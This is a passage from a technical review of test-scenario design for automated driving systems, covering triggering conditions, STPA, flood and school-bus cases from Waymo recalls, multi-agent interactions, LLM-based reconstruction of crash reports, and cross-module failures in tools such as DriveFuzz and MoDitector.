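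The designers chose trigger distances to make the scenes look right. The pedestrian starts to run when the ego vehicle is within 15 m. By the braking formula in the previous section, a fast-reacting ADS can stop in 15 m from about 48 km/h and an attentive driver from about 35 km/h, so a collision at higher speeds is weak evidence of a fault in the ADS.

The team also failed to add new objects to CARLA. Guneshka wanted a tree lying in the road but had to use CARLA's existing vending machine. This is a serious limit for a method meant to produce unfamiliar objects. The paper also proposes using the scenarios as training data, but does not measure whether they improve a network.

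### Triggering conditions

Corner-case categories start from what is unusual on the road. ISO 21448 links each triggering condition, such as glare, to the weakness it activates and the hazardous behaviour that follows. Conrad and Schildbach (2024) explain in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* that the weakness may be in the specification, for example if nobody thought of an uncommon road sign, or in performance, such as a radar's limited range.

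In one example, a car follows traffic using a radar with a narrow field of view. This works on a straight road, but on a curve the radar doesn't pick up a slower vehicle ahead until it is too late to brake, and the car hits it.

Simple geometry turns this into a test. On a curve of radius R, a vehicle at distance s along the lane appears at an angle of s / (2R) radians from the ego vehicle's heading. A radar that covers an angle θ to each side therefore detects it at

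s = 2Rθ.

Suppose θ is 5° (0.0873 radians) and the ego vehicle approaches a stationary queue at 25 m/s. On a curve with a radius of 250 m, the radar detects the queue at 44 m. A fast ADS needs 25 × 0.3 + 25² / 16 = 46.6 m to stop, so it hits the queue. On a 500 m curve, the radar detects the queue at 87 m and the car stops with 40 m to spare. At this speed, the designer should concentrate the tests around a radius of 270 m, where the detection distance equals the stopping distance.

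Conrad and Schildbach apply the standard to a planning module for German motorways. They go through its ODD and find triggering conditions such as a wrong-way driver, a car reversing in a traffic jam, drivers clearing a lane for an ambulance, and sudden water, ice or oil on the road.

Some of these conditions are worse in combination. Their planner looks six seconds ahead, and they note that at high speed this may be too short to stop for a queue just beyond that horizon. At speed v, the car covers 6v in six seconds and needs v² / (2b) to stop with braking b, so the horizon is too short once v exceeds 12b. With moderate braking of 4 m/s², this happens above 173 km/h. But the ODD also allows a friction coefficient as low as 0.15, which limits braking to about 1.5 m/s² and lowers the threshold to about 64 km/h. Testing distant queues only on dry roads would miss this.

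### Deriving triggering conditions from the harm

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, starts with the harm and works back through the commands that parts of a system give each other. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, added a last step that produces triggering conditions. Here is one derivation:

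1. Loss and hazard: somebody is injured because the vehicle comes too close to a pedestrian.
2. Control structure: the analyst draws which part commands which. The planner sends a path to the motion controller, which commands the brakes and steering, and the sensors report back.
3. Unsafe control action: for each command, the analyst asks what happens if it is missing, wrong, too early, too late, too long or too short. If the braking command is missing, the car does not stop for a pedestrian in its lane.
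4. Loss scenario: the analyst asks why the command could be missing. One possible reason is that the car's estimate of its own motion is poor.
5. Triggering condition: the analyst looks for something on the road that could spoil the estimate. A wet road, which is on the group's list, is a candidate. If the wheels slip during braking, a speed calculated from their rotation is too low, and the car may release or delay the brakes.

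The group derived 12 unsafe control actions and 103 loss scenarios from this one hazard. It removed 48 scenarios, mainly hardware and network faults, which a different standard covers, and linked the remaining 55 to 18 triggering conditions. Some of these conditions were each linked to more than 40 scenarios.

STPA therefore guides the search for causes, but it does not supply the hazards or the dangerous behaviours. The group considered two behaviours, in which the car either does not stop for a pedestrian or leaves its lane towards one. A car that stops properly and then sets off while the person is still in front of it fits neither. Graubohm and colleagues warn that if the analysts forget a behaviour, the analysis misses every cause that leads only to it. They leave open how to check that an analysis was thorough.

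### Designing a test for a flooded road

To test the triggering condition "water on the road", a designer might write a functional scenario in which the ego vehicle drives along a 40 mph city road after heavy rain. The road dips under a railway bridge, and water covers both lanes at the bottom.

The six-layer model from the second section helps to list what can vary. Here the roadside structures on layer 2 stay the same, and the values are illustrative:

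| Layer | What changes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Road | The dip limits the view of the water | Water visible from 30 to 150 m |
| 3 Temporary changes | A "road flooded" sign | Absent, present |
| 4 Dynamic objects | Another vehicle at the water | None, a truck driving through, a stranded car |
| 5 Environment | Depth of the water | 1 to 60 cm |
| 5 Environment | Light | Day, dusk, night |
| 6 Digital information | A flood warning sent to the car | None, received |

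Next, the designer checks in which cases the car can stop before the water. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), with a 0.3 s reaction and 5.9 m/s² of braking on a wet road, the car needs 5.4 + 27.1 = 32.5 m to stop. If the water becomes visible at 30 m, even a perfect ADS driving at the speed limit will reach it before stopping. With gentler braking of 3 m/s², the car needs 59 m, so visibility between about 33 and 60 m gives the most informative tests.

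The pass criterion depends on the water's depth. If the developer sets the limit at 15 cm, a car facing deeper water must stop before it or turn off, and must then stay out of the water. For a 2 cm puddle, the car should slow down and drive on. Without the shallow cases, an ADS that stops at every puddle would pass.

A camera cannot easily measure depth, because 5 cm and 50 cm of muddy water look much the same. A fair test therefore includes clues, such as a stranded car or lane markings that show through shallow water. A truck ahead can be misleading, because it can cross water that would stop a car, and an ADS that just follows the traffic ahead would fail. If there are no clues, the designer can require the car to treat the water as deep.

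The CARLA simulator's weather settings change what the cameras record but not the grip of the tyres, so the designer must lower the friction separately. Its wet roads can also look like shadows, so the perception part of this test needs better rendering or a real basin of water on a test track.

### What has gone wrong on the road

Waymo's recalls can be used to check whether this kind of design would have anticipated real failures. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and The Next Web (2026). Nobody was hurt. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

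Conrad and Schildbach list water as a category, which would have suggested a test with it. But they are concerned with lost grip, and slowing down and driving on is the right response to a thin film of water. A designer who tested only for loss of grip would have passed a car that behaves like the one in San Antonio. American flood campaigns teach drivers the relevant rule, "Turn around, don't drown".

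School buses are an even clearer case, because US traffic law requires drivers to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove past a bus's extended stop arm. By then the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding two million a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before. In a later email to the company, NHTSA's Tanya Topka mentioned a letter listing 19 cases in Austin.

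According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop, but moved on before the school bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. The report also mentions features that keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles. If one of those features made the cars move on, two requirements conflicted, and only a test involving both would have revealed it.

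Waymo updated its software, but the school bus incidents continued. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining cases in Austin from 12 and 14 January 2026. In November, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the update complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it has received no school bus citation since March (quoted in St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

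A designer working from the traffic rule would have thought of a scene with a stopped bus, but a test that ends when the car stops would have missed the defect. The oracle has to require the car to stay stopped until the lights go off, and the designer has to vary how long the lights stay on. Checking for a command that is "too short", as in STPA, leads directly to this test.

Emergency scenes show the same pattern. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Texas had already tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*). Under the Vienna Convention, an officer's instructions have long overridden traffic lights and signs, but the scenario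 is hard to build because officers' gestures vary and a simulator needs animated figures that perform them.

Some police manoeuvres are also missing from the usual lists. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a secondary summary, describes a Waymo car in California that tried to get past a patrol car during a traffic break, in which an officer holds back all the lanes to slow the traffic. An engineer working from the corner-case table would probably miss this scenario, which a police driver would think of at once.

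In all three kinds of failure, the cars reacted to the hazard and then carried on too soon. Test libraries can easily miss this if each scenario ends at the first correct reaction.

Rare objects are hard to anticipate by category. In 2025, Waymo recalled older software after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*. A category such as "unknown object" would include a chain across a driveway, but also a sofa. Engineers can be more specific by using knowledge of the sensors. For example, a thin chain reflects few laser pulses, so an engineer can ask which other objects do the same.

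Testing one vehicle at a time can miss problems caused by dark traffic signals. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars held up traffic at junctions. Waymo says its cars treat a dark signal as an all-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and so many asked at once that the answers came late. A test with one ego vehicle at one dark junction would probably not have revealed this delay.

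We can't conclude that rules and categories predict nearly every failure, because it is easy to find a rule that matches a known failure, and regulators are more likely to act on failures that break a rule. A fairer trial would be to have engineers write their tests first and then count how many later failures those tests covered. It is also unclear which of these tests Waymo had already run.

### What nobody has imagined

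Experts cannot list situations that nobody has imagined. As Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and developers are expected to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Cars also meet more new situations as a service expands. In August 2026, Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities and its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

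A designer can test for some rare objects and conditions without imagining each one. A test of whether the car stops for an obstacle it cannot classify covers a vending machine, a sofa or an object nobody has listed, provided the automated driving system does not need to recognise an object to avoid it. Similarly, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can lead to a test in which the speed estimate is wrong, whatever the cause. Such tests don't help when the right response depends on what the car has encountered, as it does with a traffic break, in which a police car weaves across lanes to slow the traffic behind it. Driving on public roads is still needed to find those cases, and estimating how many remain is a separate statistical problem.

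Generative world models can also produce rare scenes. These neural networks learn from recordings to generate what the sensors would register next, given the current scene and the ego vehicle's actions. GAIA-2, which the British developer Wayve published in 2025, generates video for several cameras and lets an engineer set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users. In February 2026, Waymo presented a model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces both camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street.

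This lets an engineer ask for an object in words instead of modelling it, which removes the problem that stopped Guneshka from using a fallen tree. It also gives perception software more realistic images than CARLA's wet roads do.

However, generated video makes it harder to define the test oracle, the rule for judging whether the car behaved correctly. In a conventional simulator, the designer sets the water to 40 cm and knows that the car must stop, whereas generated video shows water with no stated depth. Rare scenes also have the fewest recordings, so engineers have the least evidence that the generated versions are realistic.

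Someone also still has to request rare scenes such as floods. Without instructions, a world model will mostly generate ordinary traffic, because that is what most of the recordings show. A language model could write thousands of unusual requests, and engineers could then discard the absurd ones, which is much easier than inventing requests themselves. A generated flood is useful only if engineers test the ADS in it and fix what fails. Two months after Waymo showed its generated flooded street, one of its cars drove into a real flooded street.

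## How are interactions among several road users designed?

A cut-in needs only one other driver, but many harder situations need two or more road users who would each be harmless alone. For example, a parked van can hide a pedestrian until they step into the road. To build such a situation, a designer decides where each road user starts, what each one does and what triggers that action.

### Manoeuvres, positions, triggers and phases

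Designers build each road user's behaviour from elementary manoeuvres. Bagschik and colleagues' list includes following, passing, changing lane, turning and stopping safely. They define manoeuvres by relations between vehicles. For example, a car behind another in the same lane "approaches" it if driving faster and "falls back" if driving more slowly.

*Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a tool that turns accident reports into tests, uses 13 actions, such as turning, accelerating and braking, and seven starting positions relative to the ego vehicle. Because the positions are relative, the same interaction can run at any junction of a suitable shape.

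A trigger is a condition that starts an action, such as the 40 m gap in the earlier cut-in script. Triggers divide a scenario into phases, and each road user performs one manoeuvre per phase. The cut-in has three phases, in which the car follows the truck, changes lane and then drives ahead of the ego vehicle.

### How quickly the arrangements multiply

Take a motorway with three lanes and three positions in each lane, which gives nine places for cars. If the cars are interchangeable and each can perform one of six manoeuvres, the number of combinations grows like this:

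| Cars | Ways to place them | Manoeuvre combinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 1,296 |
| 3 | 84 | 216 | 18,144 |
| 4 | 126 | 1,296 | 163,296 |

Bagschik and colleagues generated 1,016 scenes for three vehicles on such a road, about 6 per cent of the 18,144. Most of the reduction comes from rules about which manoeuvres are possible, such as their rule for changing lane. The program also counts two scenes as one if the only difference is that two cars of the same type have swapped places. Without this step, there would be more than three times as many scenes.

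These rules remove impossible and duplicate scenes, but many of the remaining ones are irrelevant. For example, a third car 200 m behind the ego vehicle rarely affects what the ego vehicle does. A stricter rule keeps an agent (a simulated road user) only if it limits what the ego vehicle can do.

### Meeting at the same place and time

Suppose an ego vehicle at 10 m/s is 30 m from the point where a pedestrian will cross its path. The pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s and starts 4.5 m from that point, so both arrive after 3 s.

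If the ego vehicle slows to 5 m/s at the start, it arrives after 6 s. By then the pedestrian has walked 9 m and is 4.5 m past the crossing point. The ego vehicle passes the test without ever having to react to the pedestrian.

A much smaller change is enough to spoil the test. If the car is 1.8 m wide, the pedestrian is in its path for 1.2 s, from 2.4 to 3.6 s. A car that averages less than 30 / 3.6 = 8.3 m/s arrives too late to hit the pedestrian. A new software version that approaches crossings 2 m/s more slowly would therefore pass even if it could not detect pedestrians.

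Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, work out the same problem for a car merging into a main road. If neither vehicle changes speed, they can collide only if

|x_e / v_e − x_a / v_a| ≤ d / v_e + d / v_a,

where x is each vehicle's distance from the merge point, v is its speed, and d is the length of the danger zone on each side of that point. The subscript e stands for the ego vehicle and a for the arriving one. With equal speeds and d = 5 m, the vehicles cannot collide if their starting distances differ by more than 10 m, however carelessly the ego vehicle drives. Li and colleagues call a pass in such a test a false acceptance. They recommend that a test should fail any ego vehicle that keeps its speed unchanged.

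### Tying the agents to the ego vehicle

The simplest way to make a pedestrian and the ego vehicle meet is to start the pedestrian with a trigger. If the pedestrian takes 3 s to reach the crossing point, a distance trigger at 30 m works only when the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s. A better trigger fires when the ego vehicle, at its current speed, is 3 s from the crossing point. At 5 m/s it fires at 15 m, and the two still meet.

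The ego vehicle may also change speed after the trigger has fired, so the designer can recalculate the agent's speed at every step. If the ego vehicle slows to 5 m/s while it is still 30 m away, it will arrive in 6 s, and the pedestrian, with 4.5 m left to walk, slows to 4.5 / 6 = 0.75 m/s. OpenSCENARIO XML has a built-in action for synchronising two arrivals.

The program has to stop adjusting the pedestrian's timing at some point, or the pedestrian would slow down whenever the ego vehicle braked for them and step in front of it however well it drove. A sensible time to stop is when the ego vehicle can first see the pedestrian. After that, the pedestrian follows a fixed plan.

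*STADA* (2026) describes a looser version for cars. At every simulation step, the tool slows vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle and speeds up those behind it, in proportion to their distance from it. This keeps the vehicles close enough to interact, but real drivers do not adjust their speed to stay near one particular car.

Triggers and synchronisation also make tests harder to repeat. Two versions of the ADS that approach at different speeds will meet the pedestrian at different moments, so their results are not strictly comparable. Fixed plans avoid this but bring back the original timing problem.

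Reactive agents, which respond to what the ego vehicle does, are a third option. They behave more like real drivers, and they don't crash into the ego vehicle merely because it braked earlier than the designer expected. But they may also give way and remove the danger the designer wanted to test. Li and colleagues argue that designing agents that are both challenging and fair is as hard as designing a safe ADS.

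Even with identical agents, an ADS can behave differently from one run to the next. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by extracting tests of the planning module from whole-system runs. These smaller tests reliably reproduced the same 658 collision failures and cut reproduction time by 44 to 78 per cent.

### A van, a pedestrian and an oncoming car

The following scenario uses three agents to leave the ego vehicle only one way to avoid a collision. The ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s in the right lane of a street with two 3.5 m lanes. A van parked in a bay right beside that lane hides a pedestrian, who waits in front of the van, 1.5 m from the edge of the lane. A car approaches in the opposite lane.

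1. **Approach.** The oncoming car adjusts its speed so that it will draw level with the pedestrian at the same time as the ego vehicle.
2. **Stepping out.** When the ego vehicle is 2.6 s from the pedestrian's position, the pedestrian starts walking at 1.5 m/s and the oncoming car keeps its current speed. One second later the pedestrian reaches the edge of the lane and comes into view. The ego vehicle is now 16 m away.
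3. **Freezing.** About 1.2 s after that, the pedestrian reaches the middle of the lane, notices the traffic and stops for 5 s.
4. **Clearing.** The pedestrian walks back to the kerb, and the ego vehicle may drive on.

Each agent removes at least one escape route:

| Escape route | What removes it |
|---|---|
| See the pedestrian early and slow down gently | The van, which blocks the view |
| Steer right | The van, which stands beside the lane |
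| Steer left | The oncoming car |
| Keep going and let the pedestrian clear the lane | The pedestrian, who stops in it |
| Brake hard | Nothing |

The distance is set at 16 m so that a collision is clear evidence of a fault. By the braking formula used earlier, an attentive driver at 10 m/s needs 15.8 m to stop and a fast ADS needs 9.25 m. If the ego vehicle approaches at 5 m/s, the pedestrian comes into view at 8 m and even the attentive driver needs only 5.8 m, so the test is easier for a cautious ADS, as it should be.

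To pass the pedestrian on the left with half a metre to spare, the ego vehicle would have to cross the centre line by about 0.8 m. An oncoming car in the middle of its lane leaves 0.85 m between itself and the centre line, so the two vehicles would almost touch. But a single car blocks the opposite lane only briefly, and the ego vehicle could brake a little and then swerve behind it. A short line of cars works better if the designer wants to rule this out.

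The pedestrian stops partly because, if they kept walking, they could step in front of the oncoming car and end the run in a crash that did not involve the ego vehicle. Adding a fourth agent driving close behind the ego vehicle would be a mistake, because hard braking could then cause a rear-end crash and the ego vehicle would have no good option.

A tester should also run the scenario with each agent removed in turn. With no pedestrian, the ego vehicle should drive past the van without stopping, which an overcautious ADS might fail to do. With no oncoming car, a careful swerve may be acceptable. If the ADS crashes only when all three are present, the engineers know that the crash depends on the combination.

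### Interactions from crash reports

Designers may overlook interactions that have already injured people. Crash reports describe many of these interactions, and language models can now automate much of the work of turning a report into a scenario.

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* uses 100 crash cases from NHTSA's Crash Injury Research Engineering Network (CIREN). GPT-4o mini reads the written summary and sketch of each crash and fills in a structured description of the weather, the road, the road users and the traffic rules involved. In a second step, the model checks this description against the report. An ordinary program then turns the result into a Scenic script and replaces fixed values with ranges, so a speed of 10 m/s becomes 8 to 12 m/s.

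The researchers compared the model's descriptions of 50 cases with ones written by hand. The model described the weather and roads correctly in every case, and its accuracy for road users and traffic rules was 97 to 98 per cent. The researchers then produced 2,000 variations of each scenario, and two people compared 20 samples with the original reports. For two of the road types, more than 80 per cent of the ratings were "match", the highest grade.

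The paper gives less evidence about failures. It lists six scenarios in which Autoware broke one to three traffic rules each. The automated monitor counted 13 violations, while the two assessors counted 13 and 11. These similar counts support the monitor, but the paper does not compare its way of generating tests with any other.

Some of the reconstructed crashes are also poor tests of an ADS. In one, a driver reportedly fell asleep and drifted across the centre line into an oncoming Volkswagen, whose driver could not avoid the collision. If the ADS takes the Volkswagen's place and crashes, it may have done nothing wrong. In another, a brake failure forces a vehicle into a junction, so the case is of little use for testing how Autoware decides when to give way.

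Txt2Sce starts from California's reports of collisions involving automated vehicles. Ji and colleagues collected 387 reports and removed rear-end collisions, leaving 180. They grouped similar cases, dropped the simplest ones and kept 33 starting scenarios. The language model DeepSeek identified the number and type of road users correctly in more than 95 per cent of cases. It was less accurate on their positions (87.8 per cent) and the order of events (90.2 per cent), which the reports often leave implicit.

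The team corrected these errors by hand before building the scenarios. All 33 then ran in CARLA, and 31 matched their reports. In the other two, the road users acted at the wrong time, the same problem as with the pedestrian above.

Both tools use default speeds when a crash report gives none. The CIREN pipeline uses 10 m/s, and Txt2Sce uses 6 m/s for a car and 3 m/s for a bicycle. The arrangement of the vehicles comes from a real crash, but the gaps between them may not, so a tester should vary speeds and starting times widely instead of relying on the first reconstruction.

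Txt2Sce varies a scenario by adding one element at a time (weather, another vehicle, an event, an obstacle), each in several versions. If the elements have M₁, M₂, M₃, … versions, it produces M₁ + M₁M₂ + M₁M₂M₃ + … scenarios. With two versions of each, five elements give 62 scenarios and ten give 2,046. Because each scenario differs from its predecessor by one element, an engineer can see which addition caused a failure.

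The 33 starting scenarios grew to 4,373. The team discarded near-duplicates and ran 1,832 of them on Autoware:

| Unexpected behaviour | Number |
|---|---|
| Jerky or unnatural motion | 1,143 |
| Failure to reach the destination | 223 |
| Failure to start | 185 |
| Collision | 179 |
| Misreading a signal or obstacle | 58 |

Nearly two thirds of these are comfort problems. Some of the failures to start came from the order in which Autoware's programs launched, which has little to do with traffic. The collisions are more informative. Scenarios with two other road users produced 62.5 per cent of the collisions, although there were only about half as many of them as scenarios with one, so their collision rate was at least three times as high. Autoware was not necessarily to blame for the extra collisions, because more vehicles also mean more chances for one of them to hit it.

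### Crashes that no driver could be blamed for

This is a general objection to scripted agents. A designer can always produce a crash by sending a car into the side of the ego vehicle. Li and colleagues collected studies that had examined who caused the crashes in earlier tests:

| Source of the other vehicles' behaviour | Crashes | Share not caused by the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, constant speeds | 1,109 | 100% |
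| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 78.6% |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 32.3% |
| CARLA Leaderboard, random starts | 104 | 24.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 256–290 | 5.9–36.7% |

The share of crashes that the ego vehicle caused varies so much that a raw crash count is nearly useless for comparing test tools. For example, the ego vehicle caused only 41 of AV-Fuzzer's 192 crashes.

Li and colleagues suggest short "adverse" scenarios, in which the ego vehicle has to give way to the other vehicles. Since the other vehicles don't have to react to the ego vehicle, the designer can script their movements in advance, which makes the test repeatable. The scripted vehicles only have to obey traffic law and leave the ego vehicle enough room at the start, and if they do, the ego vehicle is at fault in any collision.

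This works well for junctions and merging, but it leaves out every situation in which another road user breaks a rule. Drivers run red lights and cut in too closely, and an ADS should brake if it can do so in time, even if a court would blame the other driver. Designers can therefore script road users to behave aggressively, as long as they first calculate that the collision is avoidable, as in the previous sections. The van scenario, for example, is a fair test even though the pedestrian behaves badly.

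### Running the ADS in every vehicle

Another answer to the objection is to let the ADS drive all the cars, because if they collide, at least one copy of the software must have made a mistake. *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents DoppelTest, which uses this approach. Each vehicle runs its own copy of Apollo 7.0 and receives the true positions of the others instead of sensor data. A genetic algorithm varies routes, starting times, traffic lights and the number of vehicles and pedestrians. It favours scenarios in which vehicles come close, cross paths, make many different decisions and break rules.

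In 240 hours of testing, DoppelTest found 165 scenarios with violations. The team checked each one by hand and attributed 123 to faults in Apollo, which they sorted into eight types. In the other 42, a scripted pedestrian walked into a slow-moving car that had the right of way. For comparison, the team ran one copy of Apollo for the same length of time among vehicles that travelled at constant speed and ignored everyone else. This produced the 1,109 collisions in the table above, and in 1,097 of them another vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind.

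The baseline is weak, since few designers would use vehicles that never brake. The 123 faults also include 40 that don't need a second vehicle, such as rolling through a stop sign. The remaining 83 are collisions, and one of them shows what is hard to script by hand:

1. Car A moves into the opposite lane to pass car B, which has stopped.
2. Car A sees car C coming towards it and stops on the centre line to give way.
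3. Car C treats car A as an obstacle, starts to drive around it and stops when it finds car B in the way.
4. Car A sees that car C has stopped and returns to its own lane, where car B is now travelling at 10 m/s. They collide.

Each step depends on how another car responded to the previous one. A designer would have to know Apollo's behaviour in detail to write this sequence in advance, and the script would stop working after the next software update.

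DoppelTest also generates redundant scenarios. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 330 of its scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct, and the rest differed only in vehicles that did not affect the outcome.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes EVITA, a tool that searches for test scenarios with many interactions of different kinds and as few vehicles as possible. EVITA counts an interaction when a vehicle changes its planned path and another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign is the likely cause. It classifies each interaction by how the plan changed, for example "further left" or "less far ahead".

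Both tools tested Apollo on the same map of a street in Sunnyvale, California, with the same computing budget:

| | EVITA | DoppelTest |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 53 | 30 |
| Distinct collisions | 14 | 4 |

Two collisions count as distinct if they differ in point of impact, relative speed or angle. EVITA also found more distinct collisions on five suburban and motorway maps with FrenetiX, a research planner. Most of EVITA's scenarios there had two to four vehicles, while most of DoppelTest's had five to eight, and a failure is much easier to diagnose with fewer vehicles.

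Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results fit this, but the Apollo results do not. On Apollo, DoppelTest and EVITA produced similar numbers of interactions and DoppelTest's were slightly more varied, yet EVITA found more than three times as many distinct collisions. Some other difference between the searches must explain at least part of the gap.

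Copies of one ADS also drive alike. If the software never tailgates, no vehicle in the test will, so these tests cannot replace scenarios with careless human drivers. They are most useful for fleets whose cars regularly meet each other, such as robotaxis. *Drivora* (2026), a newer platform that can run one ADS in several vehicles, shows a case in which the vehicles block each other and none can move. DoppelTest's checks for collisions, traffic lights and stop signs would not report this deadlock, because no vehicle crashes or runs a light. To catch it, the tester has to add a time limit for reaching the destination.

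## How do designed scenarios reveal failures that pass between modules?

A collision in the van scenario shows that the ADS failed, but engineers can't repair it until they know which module to change. Perception may have reported the pedestrian late, prediction may have forecast that they would keep walking, or planning may have braked too gently. Several modules may also have contributed, because a minor error in one can cause a wrong decision in the next.

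### A late detection in the cut-in

In another version of the motorway cut-in, the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s, but the gap is only 8 m when the other car crosses the lane marking. The lane change begins 2 s earlier, at a gap of 28 m. In this example, prediction must observe a car for 1 s before it recognises a lane change, and planning and braking take another 0.3 s. If perception reports the other car immediately, the ego vehicle starts to brake at a gap of 15 m and needs a deceleration of 3.3 m/s².

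Now suppose that low sun delays the detection by one second:

1. **Perception** leaves the car out of its list of objects for the first second.
2. **Prediction** then receives a car with no history and assumes for another second that it will stay in its lane.
3. **Planning** keeps the speed at 30 m/s, because the forecast shows a clear lane.
4. **Control** follows this plan accurately.

The brakes act after 2.3 s, when the gap is 5 m. Avoiding the car would require braking at 10 m/s², more than the tyres can deliver. Braking at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits the car at about 4.5 m/s.

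Separate tests of the four modules could easily miss this. In a 20 s recording at ten frames per second, the detector misses 10 of 200 frames and scores 95 per cent. Prediction works as designed when a tester gives it complete tracks. Planning correctly maintains the vehicle's speed if the forecast shows a clear lane, and control follows the plan.

As with the missed frame in the first section, the delay matters only because the gap is short. With a 20 m gap at the marking, the ego vehicle needs to brake at only 2.9 m/s² despite the delay, so a tester who looks at perception alone can't tell which late detections matter.

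Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, trace a similar chain in Apollo 7.0. As the car approached a junction, the prediction module gave another vehicle too low a priority and got its path wrong, so the planning module chose to overtake a third vehicle. By the time the prediction module corrected its error, the car was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 m from the misjudged vehicle. The planning module then correctly decided to give way, but the car still hit the vehicle. Stopping within 14 m would have required a deceleration of at least 4.2 m/s², and the car was skidding at times.

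Errors can also feed back to the module that produced them. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that each module may run hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, and that its output changes what the sensors record next.

### Cross-layer bugs in DriveFuzz

*Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) presents DriveFuzz, which runs a complete ADS in the CARLA simulator. It monitors only the vehicle's behaviour, recording collisions, traffic violations and cases where the car stands still for more than a minute without reason. The team tested Autoware and Behavior Agent, a simpler driving program that comes with CARLA, and found 30 new bugs. They then replayed the recordings and checked by hand whether each layer of the software had worked correctly.

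One bug in Autoware occurred only because neither of two modules accounted for the size of the ego vehicle. Perception measured the distance to an obstacle from the vehicle's centre, and planning did not add the vehicle's size, so on a turn the corner of the bumper hit a stationary car. The collision happened only if that car stood between 14.6 and 15.26 m from the ego vehicle's starting position. A tester who moved the car in steps of one metre could have skipped this 66 cm range.

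In another case, a control error led to a perception failure. A badly chosen setting made Autoware's controller cut across the kerb on sharp right turns at low speed. Perception then failed to identify objects on this unplanned path, and the car hit things such as fences or street lights. A test of perception on normal driving paths would not include the view from this path.

Other bugs occur when one module mishandles another's correct output. Autoware detected traffic lights but failed to label them, so it could not react to them. It also perceived vehicles approaching from the side or rear, but its planning module considered only objects ahead. Kim and colleagues describe only two of the 30 bugs as crossing layers and list both under a single layer, so the number of cross-module failures depends on how the engineers classify them.

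### MoDitector: looking for crashes with one cause

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, build the search around the modules. Their target is a "module-induced critical scenario", which has to meet three conditions:

- The scenario ends in a failure, which for this tool means a collision.
- The chosen module makes an error in at least one scene.
- No other module makes an error in any scene.

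The team first measured how often module errors cause failures at all. They took 100 scenarios that Pylot, an open-source research ADS, had completed normally, and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. For perception, they resized or shifted the outlines of detected objects. For prediction and planning, they moved the points of the paths. They repeated each experiment three times:

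| Module | Small error | Failures | Medium error | Failures | Large error | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | up to 10% | 3% | up to 20% | 4% | up to 50% | 19% |
| Prediction | up to 0.1 m | 1% | up to 0.5 m | 17% | up to 1 m | 45% |
| Planning | up to 0.1 m | 3% | up to 0.2 m | 15% | up to 0.5 m | 31% |

The figures are averages. Wang and colleagues report 6 per cent for medium perception errors, but their three runs (3, 1 and 9 per cent) average about 4 per cent.

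At half a metre, planning errors caused failures nearly twice as often as prediction errors, probably because fewer modules come after planning to absorb them. The experiment may understate the danger of real errors because its random noise partly cancels out from one moment to the next, whereas a forecast that a car will stay in its lane can be wrong in the same direction for a whole second. It also used scenarios that Pylot had handled without trouble, so many probably left room for error.

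### How MoDitector decides that a module erred

To apply the definition, Wang and colleagues needed an oracle for each module. They compare the module's output with the simulator's record, while trying not to blame it for errors it inherited:

| Module | What the oracle measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Mismatch between the reported and true outlines of objects, with more weight on near ones | 0.5 |
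| Prediction | Largest distance between the predicted and true paths, after correction for perception's position error | 0.1 |
| Planning | Number of points at which the planned path meets the predicted position of an object | 0 |
| Control | Difference between planned and actual position, plus the difference in speed | 0.05 |

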